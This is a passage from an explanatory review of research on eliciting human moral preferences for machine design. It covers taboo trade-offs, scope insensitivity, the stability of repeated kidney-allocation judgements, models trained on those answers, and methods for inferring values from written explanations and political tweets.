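For *Valuing public goods* (1992), Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch surveyed people in the Vancouver area by telephone. Some said what they would pay for better environmental services in general, others for better preparation for disasters, and others for rescue equipment and staff, which are a small part of such preparation. The average amounts were similar. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause, which they called moral satisfaction, and that a small cause can provide about as much of it as a large one.

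The best-known example of this insensitivity to amounts comes from a survey by William Desvousges and his colleagues. Three groups said what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The first group would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, the second $78 to save 20,000, and the third $88 to save 200,000. The first group's average comes to 4 cents per bird, about ninety times the third group's.

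Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade explained this in 1999 by suggesting that people who read the question picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that their answer expresses how they feel about that picture. On this view, a stated price is an attitude expressed in dollars. As evidence, they showed that people ranked public issues in much the same order whether they gave dollar amounts or rated each issue's importance.

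Economists replied that poor surveys were to blame. A short telephone interview leaves people unsure exactly what they would get for their money. In the bird survey, respondents also read that the birds made up well under 1%, under 1% or about 2% of the population, which are all small shares. In 1993, a panel advising the US government, led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, recommended that surveys used to value environmental damage should show that answers depend on the amount of damage. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson found that in most surveys that offered different groups different amounts, the groups offered more said they would pay more.

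The reply refutes the claim that people always ignore amounts, but its test is lenient. A survey can pass if a tenfold increase in lives saved raises the average price by only 20%, as long as the sample is large enough. Economists can defend such prices on the grounds that people have limited budgets and that the hundredth wetland may matter less than the first. But a designer who wants a single price per life still has a problem, because the price will depend on how many lives the survey mentioned.

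Ignoring amounts also doesn't clearly show that someone has a protected value. People with a protected value refuse every offer, whereas people in the bird survey named about the same price however many birds were involved. Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin found in 2007 that people with protected values seemed indifferent to amounts in one task, but were more sensitive to them than other people were in a task that drew attention to the consequences.

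### A penalty for taboo exchanges

Between an ordinary weight and an absolute limit, there is a third possibility. A person may dislike exchanging lives for money and still do it if the gain is large enough. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, added this to the standard choice model by subtracting a fixed penalty from any option that involves a taboo exchange:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … − penalty (if the option gives up something sacred for something that is not)

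Chorus (2019), in *Discrete choice analysis & taboos*, gives an everyday example of why such exchanges need special treatment. He values an hour of his time at 20 euros and would happily travel for an hour to see a friend, but he would not offer the friend 20 euros to come to him instead. The ordinary model cannot account for this because it treats an hour and 20 euros as interchangeable in every situation.

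Suppose a plan saves each taxpayer some money but causes ten deaths. Each euro saved has a weight of 0.01, each death counts 0.02 against the plan, and the penalty is 1. Rejecting the plan has a value of 0. The shares in the table come from the earlier formula for the chance of choosing one option over another.

| Plan | Ordinary model | With the penalty | Share accepting, with the penalty | With an absolute limit |
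|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 100 euros, costs 10 lives | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.2 | 45% | Nobody |
| Saves 300 euros, costs 10 lives | 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3.0 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.8 | 86% | Nobody |

The penalty makes an otherwise acceptable plan unacceptable at 100 euros, but at 300 euros the plan is acceptable despite the penalty. The penalty is therefore not an absolute limit, which would rule out the plan at any amount.

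The penalty is the same for one death as for a thousand. With these numbers, people would want just over 102 euros to accept a plan that causes one death, but only 2 euros more for each further death. That fits Baron and Spranca's idea that crossing the line is what matters, though few people would defend these prices if they saw them.

Chorus and his co-authors tested the model on 99 Dutch car commuters, who said whether they supported or opposed 16 versions of a national transport plan. Each version raised or lowered car tax by 300 euros a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. Nine versions contained a taboo exchange because they lowered tax or travel time but raised deaths or serious injuries.

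The average penalty was 1.02, and a result this large would be unlikely if there were no real aversion (p = 0.03). The ordinary model, which has no penalty, gave deaths and injuries 19% higher weights. Some of the apparent concern for lives in an ordinary survey may therefore be an objection to the exchange. An engineer who copied the inflated weights into a car would make it too cautious in situations where no money is involved.

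Most commuters did not rule out trading lives for other benefits. Twenty-nine percent supported the plan that cut tax and travel time but caused 5 more deaths and 100 more serious injuries every year. Sixteen of the 99 commuters opposed every version with a taboo exchange. Chorus treats their share as an upper bound on how many people follow an absolute rule, since some may have had other reasons, such as disliking any new plan.

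People also differed so much in their aversion that the estimates, taken literally, imply that nearly a third of commuters *liked* taboo exchanges. More likely, the bell curve assumed by the model poorly describes a population where many people don't care and a few care enormously. Chorus also tried a latent class model with two groups, one with no penalty and one with a penalty so large that it works as a limit. It put 77% of people in the first group and 23% in the second. The second figure looks too high, because only 16% of the sample behaved as if they had such a limit.

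The survey could not show whether those 16 people had a limit or just a large penalty, because every amount was fixed and nobody could turn down 3,000 euros.

### A reminder to answer realistically

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, used the same kind of model to test whether aversion to taboo exchanges persists after a reminder about real money. They asked 651 Dutch adults to choose between policies that would make more donor organs usable. The policies differed in the number of deaths among 2,000 patients on the waiting list (200 to 1,000), the patients' quality of life after a transplant (moderate or good), and the rise in everyone's health insurance premium (5 to 20 euros a month). After each choice, respondents could say they preferred the current policy.

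A random third of the respondents went straight to the choices. The others first read a short text explaining that people often overstate what they would pay in hypothetical surveys and asking them to choose as if the money were real. Half of those who read the text also answered a question meant to make them attend to it, but the question made no clear difference.

Without the reminder, respondents would pay 3.72 euros a month to prevent 100 deaths. With it, the figure fell by 0.93 euros in one group and 1.33 in the other. The amount they would pay for better quality of life stayed close to 21 euros. The amounts given without the reminder imply that moving from "moderate" to "good" quality was worth as much as preventing about 570 deaths. Some respondents may have believed this, since the improvement would benefit every transplant patient, but others may have found the two words easier to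 react to than the numbers.

The taboo penalty was almost exactly zero across the whole sample, but it differed by religion. Religious respondents would pay 3.79 euros a month to avoid a taboo exchange, while the figure for non-religious respondents was −2.90, as if they slightly preferred such exchanges. After the reminder, the religious respondents' figure fell to −0.57 in one group and 0.70 in the other. For many of these people, the original answer was probably closer to a first reaction or an expression of principle than to a limit, which should not disappear because someone mentions household budgets. Smeele and colleagues interpret the change as more reflective choosing and do not claim that anyone's convictions changed.

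Calculated from the published coefficients, the non-religious figure rises from −2.90 to about 1.4 and 2.0 euros. That is roughly as far as the religious figure fell, although the paper describes the non-religious respondents as largely unaffected. If both changes are real, the reminder brought the two groups closer together instead of correcting one of them. The changes could also be partly chance, because the estimates for each group are imprecise. Either way, the experiment only weakly supports the idea that religious people exaggerate and others do not.

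### Health against wealth in the pandemic

For *Health versus Wealth during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Lesschaeve, Glaurdić and Mochtak surveyed more than 7,000 people in Southeast Europe in April and May 2020. Respondents generally favoured saving lives even at a steep economic cost. But they were more willing to accept deaths for the sake of the economy when the health and economic consequences of lockdowns were unevenly distributed.

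One possible explanation for this pattern is that people at first take "the economy" to mean money. Once they think about who will lose a job or a business, they see a choice between one group's lives and another group's livelihoods, which seems more like a tragic trade-off than a taboo one. They may still care about life as much as before. If a designer describes the same policy as "saving 2% of GDP" and as "keeping 100,000 people in work", people may therefore refuse to trade in the first case and weigh the options carefully in the second.

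In the United States, Palma, Huseynov and Nayga (2022), in *Health versus income amid COVID-19*, had participants divide real money between a health charity and an income charity. Only 10% gave everything to health, and 5% gave everything to income. Few people acted as if health always came first, but this was a weak test of sacred values because helping a family pay its rent hardly violates one.

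Some respondents in other surveys did put deaths before everything else. *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a choice experiment in Portugal, sorted people into three classes. In one class, raising deaths to the highest level in the survey lowered a policy's value by 12.5, compared with 0.6 in the class that cared least about deaths. With a gap of 12.5 and all else equal, the standard formula gives about a 4 in a million chance that someone would choose the policy with more deaths. In this class, the estimated effect of losing 20% of household income was indistinguishable from zero, and some other weights had the wrong sign. Its members probably looked at deaths first and seldom considered anything else, so their weights on income and education are not evidence that they didn't care about those things.

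These people were also highly sensitive to the number of deaths, unlike the person who thinks one extinct species is as bad as a hundred. Someone who follows the rule "always save the most lives" ignores only the amounts of whatever is traded against lives.

### Compromises between lives

If people experienced moral demands as absolute, they should find it hard to compromise between two of them. In a similar account by the psychologists Joshua Greene and Fiery Cushman, people feel an emotional alarm against harming an innocent person, conclude by reasoning that they should save the most lives, and cannot weigh the alarm against anything else. Most dilemmas cannot test this idea because they allow only the two extreme answers.

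*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a dilemma that allows compromises between two extremes. A country that is certain to win a war can fight on with conventional weapons, which will kill millions of soldiers, or bomb civilians until the enemy surrenders, which will kill fewer people overall. It can also do some of each. In one version, fighting on would kill 6 million soldiers and full bombing 4 million civilians, and every 4 civilians sacrificed would save about 6 soldiers. The 1,745 participants judged 21 versions with different numbers, then judged them all again after a change in the story.

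Most participants (71%) chose a compromise at least once. These choices were not accidental, because people who compromised did so in 58% of the cases where they could. Participants also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Only 367 people, about a fifth, gave the same extreme answer every time, either always minimising deaths or always sparing the civilians. Those who always spared the civilians might still have accepted a trade at a higher ratio, since no version offered more than 7 soldiers for each civilian.

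Guzmán and colleagues then looked for contradictions. Someone contradicts herself if she chooses plan X when plan Y is available, and later chooses Y when X is available. Longer chains of choices can also contain contradictions. Random answers produced a median of 61 contradictions, but 59% of the compromisers produced none in the main version of the story.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Someone who always clicked the middle option would rarely contradict herself, because giving each side half of what it could get is a consistent rule. But that habit does not explain why answers varied with the numbers and the story. When neither side had wanted the war, participants gave civilians about 61% of the total weight. This fell to 49% if the civilians had supported the war and rose to 80% if the soldiers had volunteered. Participants were evidently responding to who had consented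 to the risk, which is a moral consideration.

Greene answered that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. Guzmán's team responded in *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) that this misses their main point, that the compromises were *consistent*. Whichever theory is right, the experiment shows that many people can weigh one sacred good against another. Because lives were at stake on both sides, it does not show that they would weigh lives against money.

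### Refusing in order to look good

People may also refuse to trade because they want others, or themselves, to think well of them. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested this with real money in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*. Participants in Bonn could take cash or have the researchers give 350 euros, enough to save one life on average, to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. Some faced a single choice between the donation and 100 euros. Others chose between the donation and each amount on a list from 0 to 200 euros, knowing that a computer would pick one of the amounts at random.

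The researchers also varied who would learn what each participant chose. In the private condition, not even the experimenters could connect a choice with a person. In the public condition, participants had to read their choices aloud to a committee of three. The table shows how many participants chose to save a life when the alternative was 100 euros.

| | Single choice | List of amounts |
|---|---|---|
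| Private | 59% | 48% |
| Public | 63% | 72% |

Bénabou and colleagues had predicted this reversal. Refusing 200 euros in a single question costs 200 euros, but someone who refuses every amount on the list gives up only 100 euros on average, because the computer is as likely to pick 10 as 190. The list is therefore a cheap way to appear incorruptible in front of an audience. In private, people care less about appearances, so refusing the high amounts that truly generous people refuse isn't worth the money to them. The differences between the two methods were significant only at about the 6.5% level in private and the 7% level in public, just short of the usual 5%, but being watched clearly changed people's answers more on the list than on the single choice. When the researchers replaced the donation with a university shop voucher, the method made no significant difference.

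Someone who refuses every amount on such a list gives the same answers as a person with a protected value, even if she is making a trade-off and refuses because it helps her reputation. In a hypothetical survey, she gives up nothing by refusing. Anonymity reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people also want to think well of themselves.

People who refuse a trade-off in one situation often accept one in another, which suggests that refusals don't usually come from a settled commitment to rules. In *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024), 593 participants, mostly students, made six decisions in which a good result required doing something objectionable. In one, they could lie to another participant to secure a donation for children with cancer. In others, they could pay a bribe, endorse a repugnant statement or sacrifice one life to save three. Depending on the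 decision, 20% to 44% put the rule before the result, but only about 10% did so in four or more of the six decisions. Another 10% never did.

About a quarter of participants refused to sacrifice one life to save three, whether the lives were hypothetical or depended on an actual donation. This is reassuring for anyone who has to rely on invented dilemmas. But this decision was only weakly related to the one about lying and barely predicted the other four. A designer who learns that someone would refuse to let a drone sacrifice one civilian to save three therefore has little basis for predicting what that person would refuse to let a self-driving car do.

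## Whether people give the same answer twice

Someone who refuses to let a drone sacrifice one civilian to save three might answer differently if asked again a week later. If her refusal comes from a lasting value, she should give the same answer unless something relevant has changed. If she made up her answer on the spot or clicked without reading, she has no such reason to repeat it.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022) that people hold moral judgements to a stricter standard than tastes. Nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but a person who condemns capital punishment on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday, having learned nothing new, seems inconsistent. The two judgements cannot both be correct, and without an independent check nobody can tell which one to trust.

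### One week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). About a week later they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. An average of 14% of participants per dilemma moved from one side of the scale to the other. Almost half (46%) never did so, and most of the others did so on only one or two dilemmas.

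If these people had found the two options almost equally good, they would have moved between 3 and 5, a change of 2 points. The average reversal was 3.6 points, so it seems that many participants were torn rather than indifferent and held a fairly definite opinion each time.

People's values may have stayed the same while their verdicts on particular cases changed. If so, they should judge general moral statements more consistently, but the evidence for this is mixed. The two rounds of dilemma ratings had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. For a well-known questionnaire of general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, one earlier study found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 and another found 0.46 to 0.75. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and intervals.

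### The same patients in ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, because two measurements cannot show whether a change of mind lasts. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant, and weight. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled.

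In three of these pairs, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient. The other three divided people. One compared a patient who had waited five years, had an elderly dependent and would gain 10 years of life with a patient who had waited three years, had no dependents and would gain 20 years. People chose the first patient 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the percentage of times a participant made her more frequent choice between the same two patients. Stability averaged 99% or more for the uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% for the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. In the smaller study of 19 people, stability was 90% for the one truly controversial pair.

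These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the lowest possible score is 50%. Someone who tossed a coin at all 20 presentations of a pair would score about 59% on average, since one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. If a person chooses the same patient 86% of the time, any two of her answers will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. Researchers who ask her only once can't tell whether they got her usual answer.

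The researchers tested three explanations. One was that people were answering too quickly, but on the controversial pairs participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair just described, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. Another was that people struggled to compare many features at once, but one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and answers to it were 99% stable.

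The best-supported explanation was that some pairs were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues scored every patient using each participant's estimated weights. The closer the two scores in a controversial pair, the more often participants changed their answers (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). The researchers say they have no causal evidence.

They also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Models from different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than models of different people (73%). People do not necessarily disagree with themselves on the other fifth of pairs, because sixty choices are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly. Even models trained on an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule made the same prediction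 for only 89% of pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining 9-point gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the artificial participant never made a mistake, and a real person who kept the same rule but sometimes misapplied it would also have scored below 89%.

### Five sessions with more people

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with up to five sessions about two days apart. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. The patients now had eight features, including child dependents, drinking, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six pairs again appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair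 involved more conflicts between features.

The percentages are average rates, so they do not measure how many people changed their answers. But Keswani and colleagues sorted participants into groups by how stable their answers were and how closely the models from successive sessions matched.

| | Models agreed more | Models agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
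| Answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

The researchers divided the sample at the median on each measure, so about half had to count as unstable however consistently they answered. The right-hand column's total of 202 therefore doesn't mean that 202 people changed their way of deciding. The groups can be used to compare steadier people with less steady ones, but not to estimate how common real changes of view are.

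### Four reasons for a changed answer

A person's answer can change because she makes a random error, because the choice is close, because she is still working out what she thinks, or because she has come to a different view. The invented sequences below show what ten answers to the same choice between A and B might look like for each of these reasons.

| Source of the change | Ten answers | Other signs to expect |
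|---|---|---|
| Random error | A A A B A A A A A A | Easy pairs change too |
| Close call | A B A A B B A B A A | Changes are concentrated in hard pairs, and answers are slow |
| Learning during the survey | B A B A A A A A A A | Answers settle down in later sessions |
| Real change of view | A A A A A A B B B B | The new answer lasts, and similar pairs change with it |

The close call and the real change both have a stability of 60% because the measure ignores the order of the answers. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at when the answers changed.

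Random error alone does not explain the ten-session results well, since participants almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to correct it less than 2% of the time. But both kidney studies excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks, so ordinary surveys may contain more careless answers. In the standard choice model, random influences can also change the answers of careful people, since a passing mood too weak to affect an easy decision can change a close one.

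The evidence best supports *close calls* as an explanation for changed answers. In both kidney studies, people changed their answers more often when their estimated scores for the two patients were close. This link may come partly from the measure Keswani and colleagues used, because erratic answers produce small estimated weights, and small weights make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size.

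Some changes in people's answers may also reflect learning. In the five-session study, the 196 people with more stable answers relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been discovering what they cared about or, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) report more direct evidence in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* They interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, and four changed their opinions as they talked. Perfect consistency is therefore not the ideal. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), which studies people learning to recognise techniques of social influence, points out that someone who agreed perfectly with her earlier answers could not have improved at the task.

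The evidence that people changed their views lastingly is weak. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. Those who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing one again. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, their new judgements should mostly have lasted. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People do not always know why their judgements change, so these reports are only a rough guide.

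Keswani and colleagues found weak evidence of gradual change. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), whereas random error should affect sessions a day apart as much as sessions a week apart. They also report that the least stable group's weights shifted increasingly over time, but this is less informative because their measure adds up the changes from one session to the next. It would rise even if the weights kept returning to where they started.

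### Firm values with unstable answers

Suppose Grace has two lasting convictions, that kidneys should go to people who will gain more years of life and to people who have waited longer. In the choice model, her weights are 0.2 for each year of life gained and 0.4 for each year of waiting.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Chance that Grace chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | Gains 20 years, waited 5: 4 + 2 = 6 | Gains 10 years, waited 9: 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 | 60% |
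| Clear pair | Gains 25 years, waited 5: 5 + 2 = 7 | Gains 5 years, waited 5: 1 + 2 = 3 | 98% |

If a researcher asks Grace each question twice, she will contradict herself almost half the time on the close pair (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%), but only about 4% of the time on the clear pair. Her weights are the same throughout, so her contradictions on the close pair don't show that she lacks settled values.

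Designers learn most from close pairs. Grace's answer to the clear pair reveals little about how many years of waiting offset a year of life, because many different rates would lead to the same choice. As Boerstler and colleagues note, modelling how someone decides requires her answers to difficult cases, but these are the least stable. Asking her the same question many times would help, since a 60–40 split shows roughly how close the call is, but only if her values stay the same throughout.

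### Stable answers without firm values

A person can also be consistent for reasons that have little to do with her values. Someone may always pick the patient who has been on the waiting list longest because that rule is easy to apply 600 times and gets her through the survey, but her answers will look as if they come from a moral principle.

Slight preferences that appear only when people are forced to choose, like the one for women in the crash dilemmas, may also be stable. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. People who had to choose would probably give the same answer every week, although most of them may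 not think that one drink should decide who gets a kidney.

People sometimes choose to flip a coin even when they prefer one patient. In a pilot study with 15 pairs of patients, participants who could flip a coin did so 30% of the time. Dividing those answers evenly between the patients gave the more popular patient 77% of the choices, but a second group that had to choose picked that patient 83% of the time. If the people who flipped a coin had been indifferent, the two figures should have matched. Some evidently had a preference but didn't want to decide, perhaps to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

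The five-session study also gives some reason to doubt that the people with the most stable answers understood their own values best. At the end, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. These scores matched actual choices least well in the two groups with the most stable answers, apparently because people in those groups relied on few features but rated more as important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

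### Models trained on earlier answers

Developers who train a model on one round of answers assume that the answers will still hold when the model is in use. Keswani and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on each participant's choices and using it to predict that person's other choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also trained a single language model, GPT-2, on all participants' choices. The gap shrank to 5 points, but only because this model made more errors for everyone.

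Some of these errors are unavoidable. Even a model that knew Grace's weights exactly would mispredict 40% of her answers to the close pair. Such errors should be as common the next day as two weeks later, whereas a real change in how people decide should make an old model worse over time. For the least stable group, errors did increase with time since training in three of four comparisons, but the increase was small. For models trained on the first session, the published estimates imply a rise of at most about 4 percentage points over the following four sessions, from an initial error rate of about a quarter, so most of the errors were there from the beginning. Two weeks is short, though, compared with the years a machine may be in use.

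The right remedy depends on why the answers changed. Developers can give recent answers more weight if people have changed their minds, use training methods that tolerate noise if people made random errors, or let respondents declare a tie if the case was close. If people are still learning, it is better to keep asking. Developers often cannot tell from the choices alone which of these to do. A participant who considers only years of life by the fifth session may have concluded that nothing else should count, or may just want to finish. Giving her latest answers more weight would reflect her view in the first case, but in the second it would teach the model to ignore things she still cares about.

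## Reading values from the reasons people give

Developers could find out which is true by asking the participant why she now looks only at years of life. A written reason can also reveal a motive that the researcher never considered. For example, some people answered "no" about the automated train because they wanted better brakes.

Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2023), in *Moral rhetoric in discrete choice models*, argue that multiple-choice answers often miss the nuances of abstract concepts such as moral values. A doctoral thesis from Delft, *Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models* (2022), adds that the usual models assume people have stable preferences and reveal them in their choices. But moral motives can lead people to change their minds while they think about a dilemma, or to hide their preferences for fear of disapproval. Written reasons may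 help researchers detect a change of mind, though someone who hides a preference will probably hide the reason for it too.

### Two inventories of values

To turn written reasons into data, a researcher needs a list of values to look for. One widely used list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) summarises his definition of values as deeply held beliefs that are closely tied to emotions and motivate people to pursue desirable goals, such as independence or justice, in many different situations. His original theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and security, on opposite sides. In one of his questionnaires,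 respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to make his own decisions, and rate how similar each person is to them.

The other list comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with others. According to the theory, people in all cultures share, to different degrees, five innate moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the accompanying questionnaire, people rate how much considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally affect their judgements of right and wrong.

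Neither questionnaire shows which value led to a particular choice. Someone who scores high on both care and authority might support a compulsory speed limiter because it saves lives or because drivers should obey the law. The two lists also cover different values. Schwartz's includes goals that are not especially moral, such as pleasure, while the five foundations do not include liberty. A driver who writes that nobody may control his pedal clearly expresses self-direction, but his reason doesn't obviously fit any of the five foundations.

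### An energy consultation in Friesland

Liscio and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in a participatory value evaluation, a survey in which people spend a fixed budget on policy options and explain their choices. In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted 1,376 people about its future energy policy. Each person divided 100 points among six options. "The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you" received the most points (29 on average), followed by "Inhabitants do it themselves" (22). Participants could then give reasons for each option they had supported, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 explanations.

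Four annotators read the explanations and agreed on a list of 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They linked a value to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option mentioned the value. A participant's score for a value was the total points she gave to the options linked to it.

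The researchers then adjusted these scores when they did not fit a participant's explanations. Suppose Henk gives 60 points to the municipality taking the lead, an option linked to all five values, and 40 to generating energy on a large scale in a few places, an option linked only to cost and nature. He explains only the first choice, writing that somebody has to take charge.

| Value | Score from points alone | Score after his explanation |
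|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 60 + 40 = 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 60 + 40 = 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Henk mentions leadership in his explanation, but his points rank cost and nature above it. The rule for such conflicts treats cost and nature as irrelevant to his first choice and subtracts those 60 points from them. This leaves leadership tied with cooperation and self-determination, and a tie-breaking rule puts it first because he mentioned it. The result fits what Henk wrote, but it also ranks cooperation and self-determination above cost and nature, which is odd because he mentioned none of the four. This happens because the rule lowers only the values that had ranked above the one he mentioned.

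Another rule compares a person's explanations of different options. If someone cites leadership to explain one option and self-determination to explain another, the rule stops counting self-determination towards the first option and leadership towards the second. The full method applies this rule first, then the rule for conflicts between points and explanations, and finally the tie-breaker.

### How well the methods matched human judges

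To evaluate these methods, two people who knew the consultation read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. The researchers chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. Both judges gave a verdict on 269 comparisons, but they agreed on only 122 (45%). On those 122, the methods performed as follows.

| Method | Match with the judges |
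|---|---|
| Points only | Baseline |
| Full method | 2.64 times as often as the baseline |
| Explanations only | Nearly as good as the full method |
| Rule for conflicts between points and explanations | Clearly better than the baseline |
| Rule comparing explanations of different options | Slightly worse than the baseline |

No method can match more than 100% of the verdicts, so the points-only method matched at most about 38%. One cause is that cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so it scored the full 100 points however a participant divided them. Anyone who used only the points would have concluded that the whole municipality ranked cost-effectiveness first or tied for first.

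The comparison favours the methods that use explanations, because the judges had also read those explanations. Nobody asked the participants which values mattered more to them, and Liscio and colleagues say that doing so would be the best way to improve the evaluation. Two informed readers disagreed more often than they agreed, so the explanations were often too short or vague to show how someone ranks two values.

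The choice of method also affects what a policymaker would learn about the participants as a group. On average, leadership came first in the ranking from explanations alone, while cost-effectiveness and nature came first under the full method. A municipality designing its policy around residents' most important value would get a different answer from each method, even though the judges barely favoured one method over the other.

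### Asking people to resolve the conflict

A participant's points and explanation can conflict because the software misread the explanation or because the participant was inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues propose that a program should check its interpretation with participants. If the interpretation is right, the program could prompt them to reconsider their points or add to their explanation. Since many people won't have time for this, the program would start with those whose ranking from points differs most from their ranking from explanations.

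The researchers tested this order of questioning in a simulation, using the annotators' existing labels in place of participants' replies. They trained a Dutch language model to recognise the five values, starting with explanations from 10% of the available participants and adding about 5% more in each round. The model improved quickly, but it did no better than when the researchers chose participants at random or chose the explanations for which its predictions were least certain. Even after training on all the available data, it scored only 0.64 on a scale where 1 means no errors.

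One likely reason is that a large gap between the two rankings often meant someone had written very little. Henk, for example, would be near the front of the queue because he wrote one sentence. A single short explanation leaves most values tied, so the resulting ranking looks very different from a detailed one based on points, even if the two don't contradict each other.

The simulation tested only whether follow-up questions help to train the software. Testing whether they help people understand their own values would require real conversations. A person in such a conversation who learns that her reason conflicts with her choice may change one of them just to appear consistent.

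### What politicians write and how they vote

Politicians leave public records of both their words and their choices. Szép and colleagues collected up to 100 recent tweets from each of 328 members of the European Parliament, and the texts of 24 proposals they had voted on. They wanted to know whether moral language would improve a choice model of the votes.

Their software represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then compares each text with a dictionary of words for the five moral foundations. The dictionary has separate words for virtues, such as "kindness", and vices, such as "harm", so every text gets ten scores. The sentence "I am proud of my country's history" scored 0.29 for loyalty as a virtue and close to zero for care. When the researchers tested the software on the 30 items of the moral foundations questionnaire,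 it gave the correct foundation the highest score for 27.

They first tried to predict when members would vote against their party group. A simple model used only each member's group. Adding scores from members' own tweets improved the fit a little, but not enough to justify ten more weights. On a standard measure that penalises complicated models, where lower is better, the result worsened from 4,137 to 4,204. They also tried the language of national parties and the differences between a member's language and the group's, but no version beat the simple model on this measure.

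Moral language helped much more in predicting whether members would vote for, vote against or abstain, improving the same measure from 11,014 to 10,135. But this model used the language of the proposals, so it reveals little about the voters' values. It also had ten scores for each of only 24 proposals, so some of the improvement could be a coincidence. Almost any ten differences among 24 texts would help distinguish the popular ones from the unpopular ones.

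The individual results suggest that moral language can be misleading. Members whose use of fairness language on Twitter differed more from their group's were *less* likely to vote against the group. Szép and colleagues suggest that some members vote with their group for political reasons and then use Twitter to reassure voters about their values. They also cite research in which American conservatives valued loyalty more than liberals did on the questionnaire, but liberals used more loyalty language. They therefore treat moral language as a measure of the values a text projects, which its author may not hold. A resident who anonymously explains her views on energy policy has less reason than a politician to manage her image, and her explanation is at least about the choice she made.

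### A robot that breaks household rules

Researchers can also collect reasons after people react to a machine's behaviour. In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, Ciupinska, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) had the robot iCub describe 30 household situations to participants. In each, an action violated privacy, freedom or a social norm to some degree. The researchers wanted to infer how much people cared about these values from what they accepted, without a questionnaire about values.

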